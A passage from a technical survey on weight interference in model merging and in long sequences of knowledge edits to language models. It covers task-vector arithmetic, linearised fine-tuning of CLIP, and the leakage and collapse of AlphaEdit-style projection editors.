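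$$\nabla f^\top \tau_2 \;+\; \tau_1^\top \nabla^2 f\, \tau_2 \;+\; \tfrac12\,\tau_2^\top \nabla^2 f\, \tau_2 ,$$

with all derivatives taken at $\theta_0$.

A linear model has only the first term, which is zero only when the other task's vector is orthogonal to the output gradients at this task's inputs. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* that this orthogonality is necessary and sufficient for disentanglement in the linear regime. OGD enforces the same condition, so it is exact in that regime.

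In a nonlinear network, task vectors that are orthogonal to the gradients can still interfere through the cross term $\tau_1^\top\nabla^2 f\,\tau_2$. Suppose the output on task 1's inputs is the product $ab$ of two weights that both start at zero, and that $\tau_1 = (1,0)$ and $\tau_2 = (0,1)$. The gradient at the start is zero, so both vectors are orthogonal to it. Adding either vector alone leaves the output at 0, but adding both raises it to 1, so testing the vectors one at a time would not reveal the interference.

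The number of cross terms grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. A merge of eight vectors has 28 pairs, and for any given input, 21 of them don't involve that input's task. Scaling all the vectors by $\alpha$ scales the first-order overlap by $\alpha$ and the second-order terms by $\alpha^2$, so halving the vectors removes three quarters of the second-order change. This probably helps explain why the best coefficient is typically below 1.

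### Linearised and ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether a linear model explains the success of task arithmetic in practice. They used three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on eight tasks that included recognising cars, textures, traffic signs and handwritten digits.

They compared ordinary fine-tuning with linearised fine-tuning, which trains the network's first-order expansion around $\theta_0$. They also put the task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning into the linear expansion. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models, in per cent. The "share kept" is the merged model's accuracy relative to the separate fine-tuned models. For subtraction, lower is better. The subtraction coefficient had to preserve 95% of the accuracy on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs.

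| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy after adding eight vectors | Share kept | Accuracy on a subtracted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | none | 48.4 | – | 48.4 |
| | ordinary | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| | ordinary, vectors put into linear model | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 |
| | linearised | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | none | 64.4 | – | 64.4 |
| | ordinary | 85.1 | 88.8 | 18.0 |
| | ordinary, vectors put into linear model | 75.2 | 90.0 | 12.1 |
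| | linearised | 88.5 | 93.5 | 7.9 |

CLIP left the linear regime during ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the merged model's accuracy by the fraction of the separate models' accuracy it retains gives a rough estimate of the separate models' accuracy. For ViT-B/32, this estimate is about 93% in the real network but only about 70% when the same weight changes are applied to the network's linear expansion. Roughly half of the improvement over the pretrained model's 48% therefore depended on nonlinear effects.

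Linearised fine-tuning improved both the addition and subtraction of task vectors, but the merged ViT-B/32 still lost about 15% of the separate models' accuracy. A linear model has no cross terms between task vectors, so this loss must come from first-order overlap, including any accuracy lost by choosing a smaller coefficient to limit the overlap.

The result was more extreme for randomly initialised networks. A linearised ViT-B/32 trained from random weights reached 27.8% on single tasks, but merging reduced this to 3.8%, no better than the untrained network's 5.3%. Removing the curvature didn't help because the tasks overlapped heavily. The property that keeps tasks separate in CLIP seems to develop during pretraining.

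Linearising also makes training slower and uses more memory. Liu, Qian and colleagues measured 219 milliseconds per training step for a linearised ViT-B/32, compared with 120 for the ordinary network, and about two thirds more memory. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, reported larger increases, with up to double the memory and two to three times the training time. The finished model also needs extra computation, because it is still a linear expansion and has to compute a derivative for every input. For addition, the gain from linearising was smaller for the larger model, at 3.4 points compared with 5.1 for the smaller one.

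### When language models stay in the linear regime

Some language models stay much closer to the linear regime. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define kernel behaviour, their term for linear training, by two conditions:

- **Linearisation:** each step changes the outputs by about as much as the current gradient predicts.
- **Fixed features:** the output gradients stay about the same as before training.

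Any smooth network satisfies the condition for a single step if the step is short enough. A guarantee for a whole run depends on the gradients staying fixed, which is much harder to achieve.

Malladi and colleagues studied models that fill in missing words, on 14 language tasks. They found that fine-tuning often showed kernel behaviour if a prompt turned the task into a missing-word problem, such as choosing between "great" and "terrible" to complete a sentence about a review. When they put a new classifier on top of the model instead, the kernel performed poorly. They argue that a good prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining, so the model's errors are small from the start and it can correct them without changing its weights much.

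This doesn't contradict the CLIP results, since the models and tasks were different and Malladi and colleagues focused mainly on fine-tuning with little data. But it may be relevant to the loss of refusals. A chat model can already follow instructions, so fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions might also stay nearly linear at first. If so, the sharp rise in unsafe answers that Guo and colleagues saw within 25 updates would suggest first-order overlap rather than curvature coupling.

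Adam's rescaling can break orthogonality even in the linear regime. Early in training, how much training on one input changes the output for another depends approximately on the dot product between the second input's gradient and the signs of the first input's gradient. Malladi and colleagues also cite a proof that, with large batches, no fixed kernel describes Adam in general later in training.

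### Task vectors as gradients

Another explanation of task arithmetic is that it approximates training on all the tasks together. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025), this is exact for one epoch of full-batch gradient descent. An epoch is a single step in that setting, because the gradient uses all the data at once, so

$$\tau_t = -\eta\,\nabla L_t(\theta_0).$$

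Adding the vectors with coefficient $\alpha$ therefore has the same effect as one step on the sum of the losses with learning rate $\alpha\eta$.

After more epochs, the two procedures differ by $\eta^2 C$ plus terms of order $\eta^3$. The vector $C$ contains products of each task's Hessian with the accumulated difference between the joint gradient and that task's own gradient. The procedures differ because each separate run computes gradients at parameters shaped by its own task, while joint training computes them at parameters shaped by all the tasks.

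A one-parameter example shows this. Suppose two tasks have the same loss, $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and both start from $w=0$ with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha=1$.

| Epochs | Sum of the two task vectors | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| at convergence | 2 | 1 |

The gap of 0.02 after two epochs matches the size of $\eta^2C$. By the seventh epoch the sum has passed the optimum at 1. At convergence the sum is 2, where both losses are $\tfrac12$, the same as before training. A coefficient of $\tfrac12$ fixes this completely because the tasks are identical, but a single coefficient generally can't do so for different tasks.

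As in the two-parameter example, a lower learning rate does not help if the total training time stays the same. With 20 epochs at $\eta = 0.01$ instead of two at 0.1, the sum is 0.364 and joint training gives 0.332, so the gap grows from 0.020 to 0.032. Zhou and colleagues' bound on $C$ grows with the square of the number of epochs, which cancels the benefit of a smaller $\eta$.

Matching joint training is also a weaker result than not interfering with the other tasks. If the second loss were $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$, the two task vectors would cancel after one epoch, and the merged model would match joint training exactly without having learned either task.

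#### Evidence from the first epoch

Zhou and colleagues also present evidence that the first-order approximation describes real fine-tuning fairly well. On seven vision benchmarks, the first of five epochs generally contributed the largest share of total gradient length, though less clearly on two. The gradients in the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. Merging models after one epoch of fine-tuning worked about as well as merging fully trained ones.

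A cosine of 0.8 is high for such large vectors, but it still leaves a component 0.6 times the gradient's length in directions that the first epoch did not use. This component matters little for predicting progress on the new task, but it could matter a good deal for a protected behaviour if some of it lies in that behaviour's sensitive subspace.

Fully trained models are usually better at their own tasks, so if merging them works no better than merging models trained for one epoch, interference has presumably cancelled what the extra training added. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that skill at a task does not make a model easier to merge.

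The theory covers full-batch gradient descent, but an ordinary epoch consists of many steps on small batches. The theory therefore does not show that a one-epoch task vector from a real run is an exact gradient. It also does not strictly apply to Adam.

One remedy is to merge more often. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models that alternated between short fine-tuning and merging did better than models merged once, for the same total amount of fine-tuning. In the one-parameter example, merging after every epoch reproduces joint training exactly. But frequent merging requires the separate runs to exchange weights throughout training, so developers could no longer combine models that other people had trained independently.

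### Rescaling a long run

The second-order part of a task vector also shows up when a developer makes the vector shorter. To first order, multiplying it by $\lambda$ has the same effect as training with a learning rate of $\lambda\eta$. Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, work out the difference for $L$ steps of plain stochastic gradient descent. If $G$ is the sum of the batch gradients at the starting point, the resulting weight changes are

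$$-\lambda\eta\, G + \lambda\eta^2 K \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\lambda\eta\, G + \lambda^2\eta^2 K ,$$

for a scaled vector and a scaled learning rate respectively, up to terms of order $\eta^3$. Here $K$ contains products of each batch's Hessian with the gradients of earlier batches. With one step there are no earlier batches, so $K$ is zero and the two methods coincide.

They tested this by training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on ten kinds of text, one kind at a time. After each stretch of $L$ batches, they kept only a fraction $\lambda$ of the weight change. With $L=1$, scaling the weight change and scaling the learning rate gave almost the same results. With $L=512$ and $\lambda=0.6$, scaling the weight change improved the average prediction by 0.463 bits per token, compared with 0.412 for scaling the learning rate and 0.386 for keeping the whole change.

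The two methods therefore agree after one step and differ clearly after 512, as expected if curvature effects accumulate. The formula is only a rough guide to these runs because they used AdamW and were probably too long for a second-order expansion to be accurate.

Scaling a task vector also requires models with weights between the old and new ones to perform well. Baumann and colleagues found that they did, even after long fine-tuning of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. But performance fell severely between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are separated by an amount of training closer to that used in pretraining.

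### Training for disentanglement

OrthoReg, a 2026 method by Liu, Yin and colleagues, tries to produce task vectors that interfere less. It adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight update $\Delta W$ to be orthogonal to one another and to have length 1. The penalty needs no data from other tasks. They argue that updates with this structure tend to be nearly orthogonal to the updates from other tasks.

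On ViT-B/32, the penalty raised the merged model's accuracy from 70.3% to 73.4%, and the share of the separate models' accuracy that merging preserved from 77.6% to 93.9%. Dividing the merged model's accuracy by this share suggests that the separate models' accuracy fell from about 91% to 78%, which would explain most of the rise in the share. On ViT-L/14 the share reached 100%, which Liu, Yin and colleagues interpret as a near-total absence of interference, but the separate models' accuracy seems to have fallen there too, from about 94% to 88%.

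The proof assumes a linear model. It also assumes that each input's gradient points roughly the same way as its task's vector, which need not be true. If task 1 has two inputs with output gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, its task vector might be $(2,0)$. Adding the orthogonal vector $(0,1)$ would still change the first output by $+1$ and the second by $-1$.

Liu, Qian and colleagues penalise the effect on outputs instead. They use a general dataset, such as ImageNet, as a stand-in for the unknown tasks that will later share the model's weights. One version of the penalty averages the squared first-order change in the outputs, $\|\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top\tau\|^2$, over that dataset. Another uses the squared actual change, $\|f(x;\theta_0+\tau)-f(x;\theta_0)\|^2$. The two are identical in a linear model.

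The table shows the accuracy of ViT-B/32 after adding eight vectors, with the best coefficient and with the vectors at full strength ($\alpha=1$). The original model scored 47.7%.

| Network | Penalty | Best coefficient | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised | none | 74.9 | 56.1 |
| | first-order change | 81.4 | 77.5 |
| | actual change | 81.9 | 77.9 |
| Ordinary | none | 70.3 | 20.1 |
| | first-order change | 83.7 | 48.7 |
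| | actual change | 82.2 | 75.8 |

This comparison separates overlap from curvature better than the earlier CLIP experiments did. In the linearised network, only overlap can cause interference, and the first-order penalty removed most of the loss at full strength. In the ordinary network, the same penalty worked well with a small coefficient but failed at full strength, where accuracy fell to about the level of the original model. Liu, Qian and colleagues explain this failure by saying that the sum of eight vectors leaves the region where gradients at $\theta_0$ still describe the network. Penalising the actual change prevented most of the damage.

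That success is slightly surprising, because the penalty is computed on only one task vector at a time, so it doesn't measure the cross terms directly. Perhaps much of the damage came from each vector's own second-order effect, or perhaps vectors that cause little change on their own also interact less.

The first-order penalty did much better in the largest network, ViT-L/14, where accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 90.5% at full strength. A variant that replaces the exact first-order calculation with a fixed estimate of the Fisher matrix was less reliable, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 72.8%.

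Results also depended on the stand-in dataset. With the best coefficient, the ordinary ViT-B/32 reached 83.7% accuracy when the first-order penalty used ImageNet, but only 73.4% when it used random noise, not far above the 70.3% without the penalty. Across eight stand-in datasets, merged accuracy in the linearised network was higher when the dataset's gradients covered more of the directions that mattered for the eight tasks. The correlation between poor coverage and accuracy was −0.98, or −0.76 without the two most extreme datasets.

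Measuring the actual change was also faster in the ordinary ViT-B/32. It raised the time per training step from 120 to 139 milliseconds, while the first-order penalty raised it to 271, because computing derivatives at $\theta_0$ takes longer than running the network again.

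## Thousands of knowledge edits in sequence

Knowledge editing changes single facts in a trained language model, such as who holds an office, by rewriting a few of its weight matrices. Task arithmetic usually adds a handful of large weight changes, whereas a developer who keeps a model's facts up to date may make thousands of small ones, each computed on the model as the earlier edits left it. The protected behaviour is all of the model's other knowledge. An edit takes seconds, so researchers can run sequences long enough to see a guarantee fail.

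### A layer as a table of keys and values

Most editors of this kind use a method called locate-then-edit. To locate a fact, researchers add noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore its internal states one at a time to see which ones recover the answer. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, this test identifies the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in layers 3 to 8.

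The editor then treats the second weight matrix $W$ of such an MLP as a lookup table. The input is a key $k$, which encodes a subject and a relation, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The output $Wk$ is a value, which later layers turn into "basketball". To change the answer to "baseball", the editor uses gradient descent to find a value $v$ that makes the model give that answer, then changes $W$ so that $Wk$ is close to $v$.

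Two early editors, ROME and MEMIT, differ in how strictly they enforce this. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), both balance the new fact against the old ones, but ROME requires $Wk = v$ exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error, which lets it write many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derive MEMIT's update as follows. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys for existing knowledge, and let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values. MEMIT minimises

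$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta K_0\|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\big(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\big)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1, \quad C_0 = \lambda K_0K_0^\top .$$

Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so MEMIT estimates $C_0$ from a large sample of ordinary text. A typical $\lambda$ is 15,000.

For a single new fact with key $k$ and error $r$, the output for any other key $q$ changes by

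$$r\;\frac{k^\top C_0^{-1} q}{1 + k^\top C_0^{-1} k} .$$

An edit therefore disturbs other facts in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the new key, though overlap causes less disturbance in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. MEMIT keeps this disturbance small but does not guarantee that it is zero.

### Specificity

Researchers check for this disturbance with a score called specificity, or locality. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, the model should still answer basketball for Kobe Bryant. In CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert, specificity is usually the share of such neighbouring prompts for which the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the inserted one. Efficacy is the share of edited prompts for which the inserted answer has the higher probability.

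Efficacy and specificity each compare only two answers, so a model that has stopped working scores about 50% on both. When Meng and colleagues used ROME to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J one at a time, both scores ended at 50.2%. When they used MEMIT to make the same number of edits in one batch, efficacy was 98.9% and specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%.

Some papers use a stricter version that requires the correct answer to be the model's top choice among all words. An unedited Llama3-8B has a specificity of about 89% on the looser version and 22% on the stricter one, so scores from different papers often aren't comparable.

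### AlphaEdit's guarantee

AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's compromise with a projection. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, and build a projector $P$ from those with an eigenvalue of zero. Every edit then has the form $\Delta P$. Since $PK_0 = 0$,

$$\Big(W + \sum_{t=1}^{N} \Delta_t P\Big)K_0 = WK_0$$

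for any number of edits $N$, of any size.

This is the same kind of guarantee that exact Gradient Projection Memory gives, and the same layer-by-layer induction extends it to editors that change several layers. AlphaEdit also computes its updates from a formula, so no optimiser can distort them after the projection.

AlphaEdit drops the penalty on $\Delta K_0$, which would be redundant if the projection were exact. It keeps a small penalty on the size of the update and adds another on changes to facts it wrote earlier.

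Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. Efficacy reached 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, and scores on six general language tasks held up after 3,000 edits. But specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. It did not fall on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset that tests specificity with unrelated questions. The damage was therefore concentrated in facts that resemble the edited ones. An exact projection would have protected those facts only if their keys were in the sample.

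### Leakage through the cut-off

The projection cannot be exact for these models. Keys in Llama3-8B have 14,336 entries, and a sample of 100,000 keys generally spans every direction. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^\top$ then has no zero eigenvalues, so its true null space contains only the zero vector and would allow no edits. AlphaEdit therefore treats small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cut-off as 0.01, while Liu, Liu and Li give it as 0.02.

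The bound on leakage from NSPO's cut-off applies here too. With a cut-off of 0.02, a total weight change $\Delta$ made of projected edits satisfies

$$\|\Delta K_0\| \le \sqrt{0.02}\;\|\Delta\| \approx 0.14\,\|\Delta\| .$$

The left-hand side is the change in the layer's outputs on the preserved keys (or the typical change per key, if the software averages over keys). *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) likewise bounds each edit's leakage by the size of the update times the projector's error. Such a bound is useful only while the total weight change stays small.

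Liu, Liu and Li measured leakage, $\|\Delta K_0\|$, during 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B. AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which uses no projection. This is probably because AlphaEdit lacks MEMIT's penalty on movement, which scales with each direction's eigenvalue. In a direction with an eigenvalue just under 0.02, MEMIT's usual setting gives this penalty a weight of about $15{,}000 \times 0.02 = 300$. AlphaEdit's projection leaves the same direction free, so only its general size penalty applies, with a weight of 10.

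#### Collapse after 5,000 edits

Liu, Liu and Li's own method, BetaEdit, makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It restores the penalty on $\Delta K_0$ inside the allowed subspace and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits so that it also covers the keys of facts already edited. They then ran up to 10,000 edits one at a time, which is harder than editing in batches. The table gives their strict scores on CounterFact (%). The versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit in this comparison also penalise disturbing earlier edits.

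| Model | Editor | Efficacy, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | Specificity, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 21.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |
| | BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 19.0 | 15.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
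| | BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

On Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit, whose guarantee looks exact, failed completely by 5,000 edits, while the editor designed only as a compromise still worked. The pattern was the same on Qwen3-4B. AlphaEdit lasted longer on Llama3-8B with the ZsRE dataset, where its efficacy was still 84.2% after 5,000 edits but fell to zero by 10,000.

AlphaEdit did not collapse on GPT-J, and the reason is unclear. But its specificity there fell from 13.7% to 3.9%, so the model could still learn new facts but had lost most of the neighbouring ones. BetaEdit keeps the model working for longer, but it also lost about half of its specificity on Llama3-8B between 300 and 10,000 edits.

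#### Removing one part at a time

On Llama3-8B with CounterFact, removing either of BetaEdit's two changes reduced efficacy to zero by 5,000 edits, and the MMLU score fell from 59% to 10%. On GPT-J, efficacy after 5,000 edits stayed between 95.9% and 96.6% with or without the changes.

With a leakage penalty weight of 0 or 10, both efficacy and specificity on Llama3-8B ended near zero after 5,000 edits. Larger weights prevented this, but a weight of 10,000 made it hard to write new facts. The model also collapsed when the projector was never refreshed during the 5,000 edits, but refreshing it every 1,000 edits was enough to avoid this.

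This last result complicates the explanation because a fixed projector seems to have been worse than none. The version without refreshes still had the original projector, the leakage penalty, and the penalty for disturbing earlier edits. MEMIT has both penalties but no projector, and it kept 87.1% efficacy over the same 5,000 edits. Confining thousands of edits to fewer directions may make them interfere with each other sooner, although the two editors may also have used different penalty weights.

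### Taking earlier edits into account

Penalising changes that disturb earlier edits protects those edits and, more surprisingly, the model's general abilities. After 2,000 edits with the penalty, Llama3-8B had 95.6% efficacy and scored 59.8% on MMLU. Without the penalty, efficacy was zero and the MMLU score was 10%.

Liu, Liu and Li explain this by the total weight change. With the keys of earlier edits included, MEMIT's update for the fact at step $t$ is

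$$\Delta_t = r_t k_t^\top\Big(C_0 + \sum_{s\le t} k_sk_s^\top\Big)^{-1} .$$

The sum penalizes movement along earlier keys, so each update mostly uses directions that earlier updates have not. Without it, every edit changes the weights again along the directions the keys share, and these changes accumulate.

A layer with two inputs and one output shows the effect. Suppose its weights start at $(0,0)$ and $C_0$ is the identity. The first fact has key $(1,0)$, the second has key $(0.8,\,0.6)$, and both should give the output 1. The first edit moves the weights to $(0.5,\,0)$. If the second edit ignores the first, the weights end at $(0.74,\,0.18)$, a total change of length 0.76. If it takes the first into account, they end at $(0.64,\,0.21)$, a total change of length 0.68.

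According to BetaEdit's theorem, the total change is always smaller with the history term if no two edits conflict, meaning that no two updates have a negative dot product. The result can fail without this condition. If the second fact in the example should give −1 instead, the total change is 0.53 with the history term and 0.42 without it, because the second edit largely cancels the first. Thousands of unrelated facts are unlikely to satisfy the condition for every pair, so the theorem helps explain the trend but is unlikely to guarantee it.

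Two controls support the explanation. Doubling MEMIT's preservation weight to 30,000 and replacing the earlier keys with those of random subjects each somewhat reduced the growth in the model's weights, but made edits less successful. The history term works better because it restricts weight changes only in directions that earlier edits have already used.

#### Edits anchored at the last token

Editing methods normally take the key from the last token of the subject's name, which differs from fact to fact. If they take it from the last token of the prompt instead, often a common word such as "is", many facts have nearly the same key. A matrix can't map one key to several values, so the edits overwrite one another.

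Liu, Liu and Li found that, even with the history term, efficacy on Llama3-8B was then 54.7% after 300 edits, compared with 96.8% for subject keys, and fell to zero after 2,000 edits. The same problem should arise when someone edits several facts about one person. Such edits are common in real use but absent from the standard benchmarks.

#### One at a time and all at once

In theory, if the keys and target values stay fixed, the history term ensures that making 10,000 edits one at a time gives exactly the same weights as writing all 10,000 together, because the update above is the standard recursive solution to a least-squares problem. In the small example, both methods end at $(0.64,\,0.21)$.

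Real results are very different. On GPT-J with ZsRE, Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts in one batch, and the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. In the BetaEdit experiments, MEMIT with the history term made 10,000 edits one at a time and scored zero at the end. The keys and targets evidently change during the sequence. The editor computes each of them on the current model, so damage from earlier edits affects what it writes next.

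### Growing weights

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, describe such a feedback loop. In the simplest form of ROME, an edit changes the output for key $k$ from $v_{\text{old}} = Wk$ to $v_{\text{new}}$ by adding $(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}})k^\top/\|k\|^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2-\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2} .$$

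The weights grow whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In the reported measurements, larger weights also led the editor to produce longer new values, which grew faster than the old ones. Together, these effects make the weights grow roughly exponentially, as observed with MEMIT on Llama3 and GPT-J.

Their remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, rescales every new value to a fixed length measured on the unedited model. With edits made one at a time on Llama3-8B, it delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed at about 4,000 edits, now lasted through the full sequence of 20,877. The rescaling did not make individual edits less effective. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reaches a similar result by penalising weight growth and stopping the search for each target value early, which preserved general abilities through 10,000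 edits.

This is consistent with the leakage explanation, even though rescaling leaves AlphaEdit's projector unchanged. By the bound above, leakage is at most the projector's error times the total weight change, and rescaling reduces the weight change. BetaEdit reduces leakage directly and also limits weight growth. Weight growth determines how soon the damage appears, and the projector's error lets the weight changes affect stored knowledge. Liu, Zhu and colleagues did not report $\|\Delta K_0\|$, which would show whether their runs lasted because leakage stayed low.

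### Leakage rather than curvature

AlphaEdit collapses mainly because of leakage rather than curvature. The method treats the first-order term $\Delta K_0$ as zero, but it is not. The edited layer's output $Wk$ is linear in $W$, so for a fixed key, a weight change $\Delta$ alters the output by exactly $\Delta k$, with no second-order term. If $\Delta K_0$ were zero, the rest of the network would receive the same signals as before, however strongly its loss curved.

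Nonlinear effects matter afterwards, because later layers can turn a modest error into a sudden failure, and the feedback through keys and targets makes the next edit worse. Curvature can also help decide which directions to protect, as in the editing method CrispEdit. But a more accurate Taylor expansion of the layer's output would not have prevented this collapse.

### Faulty code and single damaging edits

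Some earlier collapses had nothing to do with accumulation. ROME was notorious for "disabling edits", single facts that ruined a model at once, whether they came first or five-hundredth. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced them to the published software. ROME's update is

$$\Delta = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C_0^{-1}}{k^\top C_0^{-1}k} ,$$

where $k$ should be an average over several versions of the prompt with random text attached. The code used this average in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. With one key throughout, the denominator is always positive. With two different keys, it can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous.

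Using the averaged key everywhere made the updates orders of magnitude smaller and removed the sudden collapses. After 5,000 edits to GPT-J, made one at a time, efficacy was 97.9% with the corrected code and 62.4% with the original. But specificity with the corrected code was only 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model. The bug explains the sudden failures, but slow interference remained after the fix.

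A similar fault probably doesn't explain AlphaEdit's collapse, because its measured leakage grew steadily instead of jumping at one fact. BetaEdit also prevented the collapse at 5,000 edits by combining the leakage penalty with a refreshed projector.

Merging edits from several organisations can also move an update out of the allowed subspace. Sugawara and Okada split 5,000 AlphaEdit edits to the small model GPT-2 XL among ten parties and combined them with a published merging rule. Each party's update was almost entirely inside the subspace, but the rule multiplies each one by another matrix after the projection, much as Adam rescales a projected gradient. About 14% of the merged update's length then lay outside the subspace. Compared with making all the edits together, merging reduced specificity from 64.4% to 60.2% and edit success from 97.1% to 79.7%. A merging rule that uses the same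 projector kept the merged update inside the subspace.

### Longer sequences

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the official code with edits in batches of 100. Their main scores after 2,000 edits matched those in the original paper. After 5,000 edits, efficacy and specificity on all four models they tested were between 44% and 52%, about what a broken model would get.

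At 10,000 edits, though, GPT-J's efficacy was back at 97.8%, a recovery that Suresh and Hariharan could not explain. They also report that GPT-J's scores on general language tasks declined only gradually, which is hard to reconcile with it being unable to tell true answers from false ones at 5,000 edits. An error in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems more likely than a real collapse and recovery. The damage to Llama3-8B looks real, since its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

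They also tested refusals with XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama3-8B's score was stable for about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, though none of the edits concerned safety. A developer who checked only the facts and the usual language tasks up to 3,000 edits, as in the original evaluation, would have had no warning of the drop.

The number of separate updates seems to matter more than the number of facts. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to write 20,000 ZsRE facts into Llama-3-8B in 200 batches, and efficacy was still 86.1%. Liu, Liu and Li saw efficacy fall to zero within 10,000 single edits on the same dataset. But batching doesn't always work. In the same batched setting, AlphaEdit's efficacy ended at 6.4% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and at zero on every dataset with Mistral-7B.

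The methods tested on the longest edit sequences don't use projection. UltraEdit and Ma and colleagues' successor to it, StableEdit, rescale each batch's gradients using running averages from all earlier edits, then solve a least-squares problem with a penalty on the size of the update. After 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, StableEdit had 72.4% efficacy. Successive updates were nearly orthogonal and stayed about the same size or shrank over 20,000 edits, while AlphaEdit's updates kept growing.

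Without the rescaling, StableEdit hardly changed Mistral-7B in Ma and colleagues' ablation. Its scores were 39.1% for efficacy and 41.6% for specificity, almost exactly those of the unedited model. Ma and colleagues credit the rescaling with preventing collapse, but removing it did not damage the model in this test.

Their theory also doesn't guarantee that stored knowledge is preserved. It bounds the expected size of each update and shows that unrelated updates become orthogonal on average, but 5,000 orthogonal updates of equal length still sum to a change about 71 times as long as one update. It also assumes that the gradient statistics stabilize as editing proceeds, which is part of what a stable editor has to achieve.

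Specificity after the 500,000 edits was 53.8%, up from 38.9% for the unedited model, apparently because the edits taught the model things that helped with the test questions. The score therefore measures accuracy rather than whether answers stayed the same, so gains on some questions could offset losses on others. In the harder test by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, with 20,877 CounterFact edits made one at a time, UltraEdit's efficacy on Llama3-8B was 60.1%, and its specificity fell from 89.8% before editing to 43.9%.

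## Constraining updates by curvature

AlphaEdit protects a model's knowledge by keeping each edited layer's outputs the same on recorded inputs. One can instead protect the model's final predictions and use curvature to find the weight changes that barely affect them. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, was an early version. It estimates the Fisher information $F_i$ of each parameter on the old task and adds a penalty to the new task's loss,

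$$\tfrac{\mu}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2 ,$$

so that parameters that matter for the old task move less. This constraint is soft, because a strong enough gradient from the new task can outweigh the penalty. It also treats each parameter separately and so misses sensitive directions that combine many of them.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, replace the penalty with a projection and apply it to language models with billions of parameters.

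### The constrained problem

CrispEdit starts from the problem

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(L_{\text{cap}}(\theta),\,L_{\text{cap}}(\theta_0)\big)\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the loss on reference texts that stand for the model's existing capabilities and $d$ is a measure of change. If $d$ is the plain difference and the original model sits at a minimum of $L_{\text{cap}}$, the constraint is roughly $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\varepsilon$. But developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum, so the linear term does not vanish.

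The Bregman divergence gets around this. For an example on which the network's output is $f_\theta$ and the loss is $\ell$, it is

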